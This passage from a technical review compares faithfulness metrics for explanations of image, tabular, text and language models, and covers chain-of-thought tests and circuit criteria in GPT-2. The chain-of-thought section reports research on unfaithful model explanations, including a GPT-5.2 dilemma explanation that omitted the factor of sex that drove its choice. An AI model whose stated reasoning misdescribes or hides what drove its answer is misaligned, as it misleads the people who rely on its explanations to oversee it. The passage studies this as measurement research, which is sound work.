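- Internal consistency: different metrics give correlated scores to the same method's maps.

They measure inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's α:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Suppose one image ranks three methods 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2. The squared differences between each method's two ranks are 0, 1 and 1, so D_o is their average, 0.67. D_e is the average squared difference between two ranks drawn at random from all six, which is 1.6. This gives α = 1 − 0.67/1.6 = 0.58.

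In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues applied these tests to one network trained on CIFAR-10, with four attribution methods and an edge detector for comparison. They scored the maps with AOPC, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and with the faithfulness estimate, which correlates each pixel's attribution with the change in score when that pixel alone changes. They concluded that the metrics were unreliable on individual images and did not measure the same property. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the dataset's mean could also change the results considerably.

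A low α doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed, because one method may really be more faithful on some images and another on others. High inter-method reliability can also be misleading. Edin and colleagues showed that the possible range of AOPC depends on the model and input, so all methods can score higher on an image with a high range, regardless of how well the metric measures faithfulness.

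*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising α by changing how the classifier is trained. If this works, some of the inconsistency comes from the classifier rather than the metric. But this method would not help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, since retraining produces a different one.

### Agreement between metrics on images

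Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared 14 metrics on nine explanation methods and three dummy methods. The dummies were a random map, an edge detector and a bright spot fixed at the centre of the image. They used 2,000 images from ImageNet with two networks and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with one. These are some of the values of Kendall's τ between pairs of metrics:

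| Metrics | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures of how concentrated an explanation is | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Average and maximum change when the input changes slightly | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Randomising the weights, explaining a random class instead | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate | 0.82 | 0.73 | not significant |

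The first two rows contain near-duplicates, so their agreement is unsurprising. Among the six faithfulness metrics, no pair had a significant correlation in all three settings. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because two metrics could agree moderately and still miss significance. With only 12 methods to rank and 15 pairs of metrics to test, τ has to reach about 0.65 to pass the strictest step of the multiple-testing correction that Stassin and colleagues used.

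The rankings of the three dummy methods are stronger evidence of a problem, because at least some of those rankings must be wrong under any definition of faithfulness. None of the three methods tries to find the pixels that matter to the network, but no faithfulness metric ranked all three consistently low. Two removal metrics ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50, and one metric ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on the other.

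In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 methods with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. They used nine datasets of images, 3D volumes and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points in space), with three networks for each dataset. They measured agreement by testing whether different metrics gave a method ranks that were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, this was true in a large majority of cases for three methods that approximate Shapley values. For occlusion, gradient times input and two others, it was true in only about 27% of cases, compared with the 10% expected by chance. These results are based on metrics for stability and conciseness as well as faithfulness.

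Klein and colleagues also published each metric's ranking of the methods. For the 14 methods they ran on point clouds, these rankings give the following Spearman coefficients between faithfulness metrics. The last column leaves out three methods that build their maps from a transformer's attention weights.

| Metrics | All 14 methods | Without the attention methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, deletion | 0.75 | 0.48 |
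| Insertion, deletion | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| ROAD, deletion | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Infidelity, deletion | −0.56 | −0.10 |

Pixel flipping and deletion agree best. Both remove the top-ranked features and measure how the score changes. However, metrics with similar mechanisms don't always agree. Faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate both correlate attributions with changes in the score, yet they barely agree here, although they agreed well in Stassin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. ROAD and deletion both remove important features but replace them with different values.

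The three attention methods account for much of both the agreement and the disagreement between metrics. Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion rank them in the last three places, while ROAD ranks them in the first three. Without them, every coefficient in the table is too small to be significant with 11 methods. An agreement statistic therefore depends on which methods a study includes. The attention methods run only on transformers, so their scores come from fewer networks than the other methods' scores, and this may partly explain their unusual ranks.

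On 3D volumes, faithfulness correlation, the faithfulness estimate and a third metric gave all 17 methods exactly the same ranks. This may reflect ties that the software broke by list position rather than real agreement. If we leave out four methods, the ranks of the other 13 follow the order in which Klein and colleagues list them, apart from one swap.

### Agreement on tables and documents

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compares three metrics on one synthetic and four real tabular datasets. It tests three attribution methods with four baselines each and includes random attributions as a control. The first metric, PGI, adds noise to the top features. The second, ablation, disturbs the features in order of importance and tracks how well the model still performs. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of a set of explanations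 with the shapes of the other sets and favours the set most like the rest.

Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus among the metrics. But PGI and ablation ranked the same three combinations of method and baseline highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. Their rankings differed only lower down, which matters less to someone who wants the best explanation. Bottleneck distance usually ranked different combinations highest. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it has no built-in notion of faithfulness and would probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates were poor. Its disagreement with the other two is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness metrics conflict.

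In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works by sampling) and feature ablation on 32 datasets, with three types of model. Feature ablation, the tabular form of occlusion, replaces one feature at a time with its mean. They scored the explanations with the faithfulness estimate and with selectivity, which removes features in order of importance and tracks the model's score. They reported average scores for ten groups of models, sorted by how well the models predict, but did not compute a correlation between the two metrics.

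On inputs that all the models classified correctly, feature ablation ranked first on the faithfulness estimate in all ten groups and on selectivity in nine. Of the other two methods, the faithfulness estimate ranked KernelSHAP higher in all ten groups, while selectivity ranked LIME higher in eight. The selectivity differences in those eight groups were only 0.002 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this reversal could easily be noise. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation does so well on the faithfulness estimate because both change features in a similar way. If both used the same replacement values, the correlation that the estimate measures would be exactly 1.

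*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports more agreement than earlier work. It tested 13 methods with 17 metrics on models that read scanned documents using their text, layout and image, and found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics across eight datasets and four models. The researchers removed some common sources of variation by adding up every method's attributions over the same units, whole words and image patches. They also tested candidate baselines by replacing random parts of the input with each one and measuring how the model's performance changed. They did not compare this with a less controlled setup, so the higher agreement could also come from the type of data.

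Saifullah and colleagues single out monotonicity and infidelity as unreliable. But infidelity, which they computed with noise, may differ from the removal metrics simply because it depends on the attribution values and not just their order.

### Changing the network, the dataset or the removal order

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), Duan, Li and colleagues used only removal tests to rank eight attribution methods in 26 test cases. Each case combined an image network, a dataset and a removal order (most relevant pixels first or least relevant first). They called the correlation between two rankings strong if its Spearman coefficient was above 0.8. Rankings correlated strongly in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and in none of the nine comparisons between the two removal orders. That last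 result fits the earlier distinction between features that a prediction depends on and features that are enough to support it.

Small differences between neighbouring methods can't explain these results. With eight methods, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on still leaves a coefficient of 0.90. For the coefficient to fall below 0.8, some methods have to move more than one place. Guided backpropagation, for example, did very well with a VGG-19 network on ImageNet but came third from last with the same network design on photographs of food.

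The rankings were much steadier while a single network was being trained. For a ResNet-18 learning to classify satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the data were almost the same as the ranking after 200. The ranking after 50 differed slightly more. This suggests that the test gives repeatable results on similar networks, and that the larger changes between settings are not just random error. It doesn't show that any of the rankings is right, because a biased test would be repeatable too.

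Klein and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Within the same type of data, rankings usually carried over between datasets and between networks, with exceptions for layer-wise relevance propagation and the GradCAM family. The choice of methods may explain the difference. Duan and colleagues used eight methods that all pass signals back through the network, while Klein and colleagues also included LIME and KernelSHAP, which almost always did badly on images. LIME came 16th or 17th out of 17 on seven of the 11 faithfulness metrics. A few methods that are always near the bottom make two rankings look more alike, even if the order of the others changes.

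### Noise, tuning and pooled data

A single metric can rank the same methods differently when its settings change. Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare baselines for integrated gradients on a dataset of spam emails. When they added noise to the top 11 features or fewer, the best baseline was a set of emails from the opposite class. For 12 to 41 features, the best was a sample of the training data, and for more than 41 it was the median of each feature. Changing the type of noise also changed the ranking, and with one type, random attributions ranked above the median baseline.

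The replacement value has a similar effect on removal tests, as *Back to the Baseline* also found. For one pair of metrics on ImageNet, Stassin and colleagues measured a τ of −0.67 with white as the replacement and −0.01 with random values from the image's own range. A study using only one of these replacements would therefore report either a strong conflict between the two metrics or no relationship. Selectivity, one of the six faithfulness metrics, was much less sensitive to the replacement value. It removes whole patches instead of single pixels, and its rankings under different replacements always correlated above 0.85.

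Pooling results across datasets and models can hide disagreement between metrics. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that measures how well a predictor built from the attributions reproduces the model's output. Its Spearman correlation with the faithfulness correlation metric was 0.63 when all results were pooled, but 0.45 within a single dataset, model and data split. The pooled figure may be higher because some models are easier to explain than others, so every method does better on them under both metrics. The lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing a method for one model.

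Better controls have not removed the disagreement. Duan and colleagues replaced their removal procedure with ROAD, which was designed to make rankings more consistent, but found no strong correlations between the four cases they tried. In *DocXEval*, infidelity and monotonicity still diverged from the other metrics, despite common units and tested baselines. No study here controlled the settings, the sampling error and the choice of methods together, so how much of the disagreement each one causes remains unknown.

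### Averaging the rankings

Several researchers respond to the disagreement by combining rankings. Klein and colleagues argue against averaging raw scores, because metrics have different units and a few extreme values can dominate the result. They instead rank the methods under each metric, then report the average and standard deviation of each method's ranks. They recommend expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, as a first choice for many situations. On point clouds, however, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle.

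Duan and colleagues combine test cases rather than metrics. If P is the share of cases in which method p outranks method q, they look for scores κ that satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

for all pairs as nearly as possible. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07. If the logarithm is natural, this gap corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases, or between 14 and 15 out of 26. The leaderboard therefore gives little reason to prefer one to the other, though it clearly separates both from the last method, which scored −3.97.

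Averaging makes sense when the rankings are noisy measurements of the same thing, since independent errors tend to cancel. Duan and colleagues hope that a wider range of test cases will also reduce the bias caused by removing pixels. This would work only if the bias favoured different methods in different cases. Their average describes performance across many networks, but someone explaining a particular network needs to know which method works on that one.

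When metrics measure different things, it is unclear what their average means. One attention method had an average rank of 8.9 on point clouds, although four metrics ranked it between first and third and the other seven between tenth and fourteenth. The standard deviation that Klein and colleagues report reveals this split. But neither the average nor the standard deviation shows which metrics ranked the method highly, and a user needs that information to know whether the model depends on the highlighted features.

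The average also depends on how many metrics of each kind a study includes. Four of the 11 faithfulness metrics in Klein and colleagues' benchmark (pixel flipping, region perturbation, insertion and deletion) remove or restore features in order of importance. It is defensible to count these as four metrics or as one. If we average each method's ranks on the four and count the result as one metric, the method that uses raw attention weights rises from joint eighth to third on point clouds.

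Sarpong and Commey recommend using several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree. This keeps information that an average discards, but readers still have to decide which of the conflicting results is relevant to their question.

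## Attempts to test the metrics themselves

When metrics disagree, one can test which ones to trust instead of averaging them. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) opens with an example of such disagreement on one sentence from a film review. Sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four, while a metric that measures what fraction of the top-ranked words one must delete before the predicted class changes ranked it first.

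Their idea is to collect pairs of explanations (u, v) in which u is known to be more faithful, and count how often a metric F agrees. They call the result diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v) \approx \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[u \succ_F v\big]$$

Here Z is the collection of pairs, and the indicator is 1 when F scores u as strictly more faithful than v. Since nobody knows which explanation of a real network is better, Chan and colleagues use pairs in which u is very likely better. In each pair, u is the output of LIME, occlusion, gradient saliency or integrated gradients, and v assigns every word a random number between 0 and 1. They prove that if u is better in each pair with probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε, apart from sampling error.

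In 2022 they drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two networks. These are the average percentages, with the average number of times each metric has to run the model:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
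| Fraction of words needed to change the class | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate by this standard and take little compute. But even comprehensiveness did not score the real explanation higher than random numbers about a quarter of the time.

The score in the last row is misleadingly low because deleting one word rarely changes the class, so most pairs tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Ties may also help explain why Zhao and Aletras, in 2023, measured diagnosticity of only 0.39 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.35 for normalised sufficiency, about half the earlier figures. Normalising alone can't reorder explanations of the same input, but their versions also set negative changes to zero, which can create ties. Their partial-erasure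 versions scored higher, at 0.53 and 0.46. The two studies also used different attribution methods and partly different datasets, so ties are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Distinguishing explanations from random numbers is an easy test anyway. A rule could simply count how many of an explanation's top words appear in a dictionary of sentiment words. It would never run the classifier, yet it would probably score LIME's explanations of film reviews higher than random ones most of the time. It would therefore have high diagnosticity while measuring only plausibility. The error bound doesn't help, because it applies only to pairs like those in the collection. People have to choose between methods such as SHAP and LIME, and a metric that can distinguish SHAP from noise may still be useless for that.

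### Testing a metric's stability

Metrics can also be tested by changing the input, the explanations or the model and checking whether the scores respond as they should. If adding a little noise to the input leaves the model's output unchanged, the metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay about the same. Replacing the explanations with random ones or scrambling the model should change the scores. A metric that always returned 5 would pass the first check but fail the second. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework for identifying reliable metrics.

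Stability is useful, but a stable metric can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a metric could score every attribution by its similarity to the model's gradient. Where the gradient is stable, slight noise would barely change the score, while random explanations would change it a lot, so the metric would pass both checks. But the gradient would get a perfect faithfulness score by definition.

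### Planted ground truth and the circularity objection

Tests of metrics, like tests of explanations, lack ground truth. Testing a metric requires explanations of known quality, but knowing their quality seems to require a metric that already works. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, calls this a paradox. Diagnosticity avoids it only by assuming that established methods produce more faithful explanations than random numbers do.

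One way to test a metric is to build a model when we know in advance what it will rely on. Suppose we add a watermark to every photograph of a dog and to no photograph of a cat, then train a classifier. To check that it relies on the watermark, we move the watermark to the cats. If the classifier now labels the cats as dogs and the unmarked dogs as cats, it does. An explanation that names the watermark is then better than one that names the dog's ears, and a metric that scores the ears higher is wrong. Yeh and colleagues similarly trained classifiers to use only a picture or only its caption, but used them to test explanations rather than metrics. Circuit researchers also test their methods on networks with known mechanisms.

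The check is essential, because the trained model may ignore a redundant clue.

Planting answers the circularity objection for gross errors but does much less to resolve the disagreements described in earlier sections. When a classifier uses only the watermark, deleting the watermark destroys the prediction and keeping only the watermark preserves it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both pass this test because they score the right explanation higher. The two metrics conflict when features interact, as in the either-word classifier, and knowing that classifier's rule doesn't settle which metric is right.

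Chan and colleagues suggest that future work test the metrics on linear regression, because its correct explanation can be read off the model. But ranking features by weight can give a different order from ranking them by weight times value, as in the earlier linear example. The ranking that a test treats as correct determines which metrics pass.

Researchers can sometimes find a fault in a metric without knowing the correct explanations, by tracing how the fault arises. In 2019, many popular methods scored no better than random on ROAR, Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. Cai and colleagues trace part of this result to features with negative attributions, which remain when the features with the highest values are removed first. Such features can carry a lot of information about the correct class. For example, if "kite" and "hawk" start with equal logits and a wing shape adds 1 to the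 logit for "kite" and 3 to the logit for "hawk", the probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.12. The wing shape therefore gets a negative attribution even though it raised the logit for "kite". It stays in the image, and a retrained network can learn to recognise kites by it.

Ranking features by magnitude instead changed the result for integrated gradients. With 90% of the features removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 6% lower than with random removal, as it should be for a good attribution. The wing example gives a reason to prefer this version of the test that doesn't depend on the method's reputation. Preferring it merely because a respected method does well on it would be circular.

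### Explanations that language models write

Language models can also explain themselves in words, either after giving an answer or before it, in a chain of thought (the reasoning steps a model writes on the way to its answer). Such text can claim almost anything about the model, so researchers have invented separate tests for it:

| Test | What the tester does | What counts in the explanation's favour |
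|---|---|---|
| Input editing | Inserts a word or a hint into the question | If the answer changes, the explanation mentions the insertion |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
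| CC-SHAP | Computes Shapley values for the answer and for the explanation | The same input words matter for both |
| Unlearning | Removes the knowledge behind one step from the model's weights | The answer changes |
| Simulatability | Shows the explanation to an observer | The observer predicts the model's answers better |

Many of these tests have a yes-or-no version and a graded version, which measures how far the probability of the original answer falls.

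The filler-token test measures whether the written words influenced the answer, while the unlearning test measures whether the stated knowledge did. Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and writes that Paris is the French seat of government. Replacing that sentence with dots won't change the answer, because the fact is also stored in the model's weights, so the filler-token test counts against the explanation. Removing the fact from the weights may well change the answer, and then the unlearning test counts in the explanation's favour.

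Input editing can also mislead, because a hint might push a model towards an argument that the model then uses and reports accurately without mentioning the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) accept that some chains of thought are unfaithful, but argue that leaving out the hint isn't proof of unfaithfulness. They advise against relying on hint tests alone.

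*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) proposes a test based on activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another. The test aims to account for the model's internal computation while avoiding out-of-distribution inputs. By this measure, models with alignment tuning (further training to behave as people want) tended to give more faithful explanations.

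Dhaini and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness metrics to choose which of a model's explanations to include in a prompt as worked examples. The metrics disagreed substantially, so the choice of metric changed the selection and how much it helped. But because the model had originally got these examples wrong and wrote the explanations after receiving the right answers, it is unclear what decision the explanations could be faithful to.

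### Editing a model to create faithful and unfaithful explanations

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava test metrics by editing different beliefs into two copies of a language model. For example, they edit one copy to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer, then ask both "Is Rihanna a singer?" Both copies should answer "no". The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, although it reads equally well for both. Random text would be a poor choice for the unfaithful explanation, because any metric could give gibberish a low score. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which a metric, applied to one copy, gives the better score to the explanation that matches that copy's edit.

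They made most edits by putting the altered fact into the prompt, and wrote the explanations themselves so that each one stated the edited belief. The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects in a category, and answering multi-step questions. These scores are from the November 2025 version, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second. Choosing at random would score 0.5.

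| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
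| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Only the filler-token test did significantly better than chance in every setting, and only in its graded version. With Qwen on the fact-checking task, the yes-or-no version scored 0.50, which is chance level.

An earlier version of the study, a preprint from February 2025, reached a much more negative conclusion, that all the tested metrics often failed to beat chance. In that version, simulatability scored 0.01 on facts with Qwen because the formula counted ties as failures. The later score of 0.50 would be expected if ties count as half. Ties can't explain why the graded filler-token score for Gemma on facts rose from 0.28 to 0.89. A result that changes that much between versions of a study needs independent replication.

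The test also depends on the models adopting the planted beliefs. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing how predictable the two explanations were to each model. The faithful explanation was more predictable in nearly every pair on the fact-checking task, but in less than half of the pairs on the analogy task. They therefore call the analogy results, which include CC-SHAP's best score, unreliable.

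Another advantage of fact-checking is that a "no" is evidence that the edit worked, because the unedited model should say that Rihanna is a singer. The counting task, by contrast, asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, so the right answer is 2 both before and after the edit. A model that ignored the edit would also answer 2, and the explanation labelled faithful would then be false.

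Input editing can't be tested this way. It requires the model to write a new explanation for the altered question, so it can't score explanations that someone else supplies.

### Training a model to do well on one test

If two tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (May 2026), using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and measured how its results on the other tests changed.

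| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A test that alters the reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The other tests, OpenBookQA (science questions) | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | The other tests, LogiQA (logic questions) | 23 of 25 |
| A test that alters the reasoning | Another test of that kind, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| A test that alters the reasoning | Another test of that kind, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

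Improvement carried over least reliably between the four tests that alter the reasoning, even though they look most alike. These tests conflict partly because paraphrasing rewards an answer that stays the same when the text changes, while the others reward an answer that changes with it. A model whose answer depends on the exact wording of its reasoning could do well on added mistakes and badly on paraphrases.

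The gains were also small. The unlearning score is the share of reasoning steps whose removal changes the answer, and training on filler tokens raised it by 4 percentage points on OpenBookQA. This was still about 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly.

Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the better training target for broad improvement, but this doesn't show that it is the most accurate measure of faithfulness. Training changes the model as well as its explanations, and two scores can rise together because both reward some third property. Sun and colleagues found that the gains shared by several tests typically came from closer agreement between the reasoning and the final answer, which a model could achieve by writing tidier justifications.

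### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure what an observer can learn from an explanation. They show a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. Normalised simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

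$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.3.

Their February 2026 experiments covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. To keep the second question realistic, they took it from the same dataset and let it differ from the first in at most two features. Every model's explanations raised prediction accuracy when averaged over five predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%.

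An explanation could help the predictor simply by reminding it of general facts about heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain information specific to that model.

In about 5% to 15% of cases, however, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it avoids taking action when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men. A model with a good average NSG can still give explanations that omit a factor like this one, which may be the factor the reader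 wants to know about. An explanation that predicts answers well may also misdescribe the steps that led to them.

These gains do not necessarily contradict simulatability's chance-level scores in the model-editing study, because the two studies asked the observer to predict different things. In the editing study, the observer predicted the answer to the original question, and both explanations of why Rihanna is not a singer lead to the same answer, "no". If the question had been "Is Rihanna a researcher?", only the faithful explanation would have led the observer to the edited model's answer.

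## Circuits: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Circuit researchers look directly for the internal steps that produce a model's answers. Their most studied example in language models is a small grammatical task. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has to supply the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

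Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over many such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. The main steps are:

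1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John", the subject.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The circuit also includes heads that help detect the repetition, two heads that push against the right answer, and eight backup heads.

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. The averages preserve the grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C works normally, F(M) the same for the full model, and C∖K the circuit without the heads in K. Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to match the model:

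$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

Completeness requires the two to keep matching when both lose the same heads:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to matter in some context:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. An appendix table implies a lower F(C) of 2.62, which would be 74%.

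### Backup heads and the need for subsets

Suppose a model contains two identical pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism. Removing that pathway from both the circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the circuit is now empty while the model still answers correctly.

GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup name movers, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Judged by that 5%, the name movers would look unimportant, although they do most of the copying in the intact model.

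Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that lacks the backup heads, the heads that suppress the answer, and a few others. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But the full circuit was more complete. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the simpler circuit did much worse than the model, while the full circuit stayed close to it.

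But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. A search for the most damaging ones found a gap of 3.09 for the full circuit, almost as large as the model's whole score of 3.56, and similarly large gaps for the simpler one. The full circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion as written, though its failures are harder to find. It does better on minimality, since every head changed the score by at least 1% of 3.56 in some context. For two of the backup heads, the score changed only from 0.45 to 0.41.

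### How the terms changed

Later papers use the same words for different quantities. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) measures completeness by removing the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the newer pair of scores as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

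where m is the average performance, C̄ is everything outside the circuit, and ∅ means that every component is ablated. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, as *RelP* (2025) also states, so a low completeness score is now good.

Arora and colleagues credit both metrics partly to Wang and colleagues, but the newer completeness is a weaker requirement. If K is the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues' formula compares an empty circuit with the model minus the circuit, which is what the newer score measures. If K is empty, the formula gives the faithfulness gap. The newer pair therefore checks only these two extreme subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the newer version because sampling too few subsets can make the original unreliable. This is a fair practical reason, but it leaves out the subsets in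 between, which can expose a missing backup.

For example, a model might score 1 if it has a finder, which detects the repeated name, and at least one of two movers, a main mover and a backup mover. Otherwise it scores 0. The proposed circuit contains the finder and the main mover.

| Removed from both | Score of the circuit | Score of the model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| finder | 0 | 0 |
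| main mover | 0 | 1 |
| finder and main mover | 0 | 0 |

The top row gives a faithfulness of 1 and the bottom row a completeness of 0, so the circuit is perfect by the newer definitions. By the original definition it is incomplete, because the model still works without the main mover but the circuit doesn't. Any circuit that is complete by the original definition is also complete by the newer one, because a circuit that matches the model for every subset K also matches it when K is the whole circuit.

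Arora and colleagues report near-perfect scores on both newer metrics for about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, on a task that requires matching a verb to its subject. These scores are good evidence that the neurons control the behaviour, but they don't rule out backups like those in the example.

### The trade-off with size

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the whole model is always a perfectly faithful and complete circuit. These two criteria are therefore informative only alongside a limit on size. Many papers now replace the original minimality test with a count. Chen and colleagues use the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a weighted count in which a component counts as all its outgoing connections, and one of its d neurons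 counts as 1/d of them. A count is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether any particular connection matters.

When circuit size is limited, the most faithful circuit may not be the most complete. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds the outputs of two logic gates. In a simplified version, the score is (A₁ and A₂) + (A₃ or A₄), where each gate contributes 0 or 1 and a circuit consists of some of the four components.

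| Circuit | Faithfulness (ideal 1) | Completeness (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 0.5 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 0.5 | 0 |
| all four | 1 | 0 |

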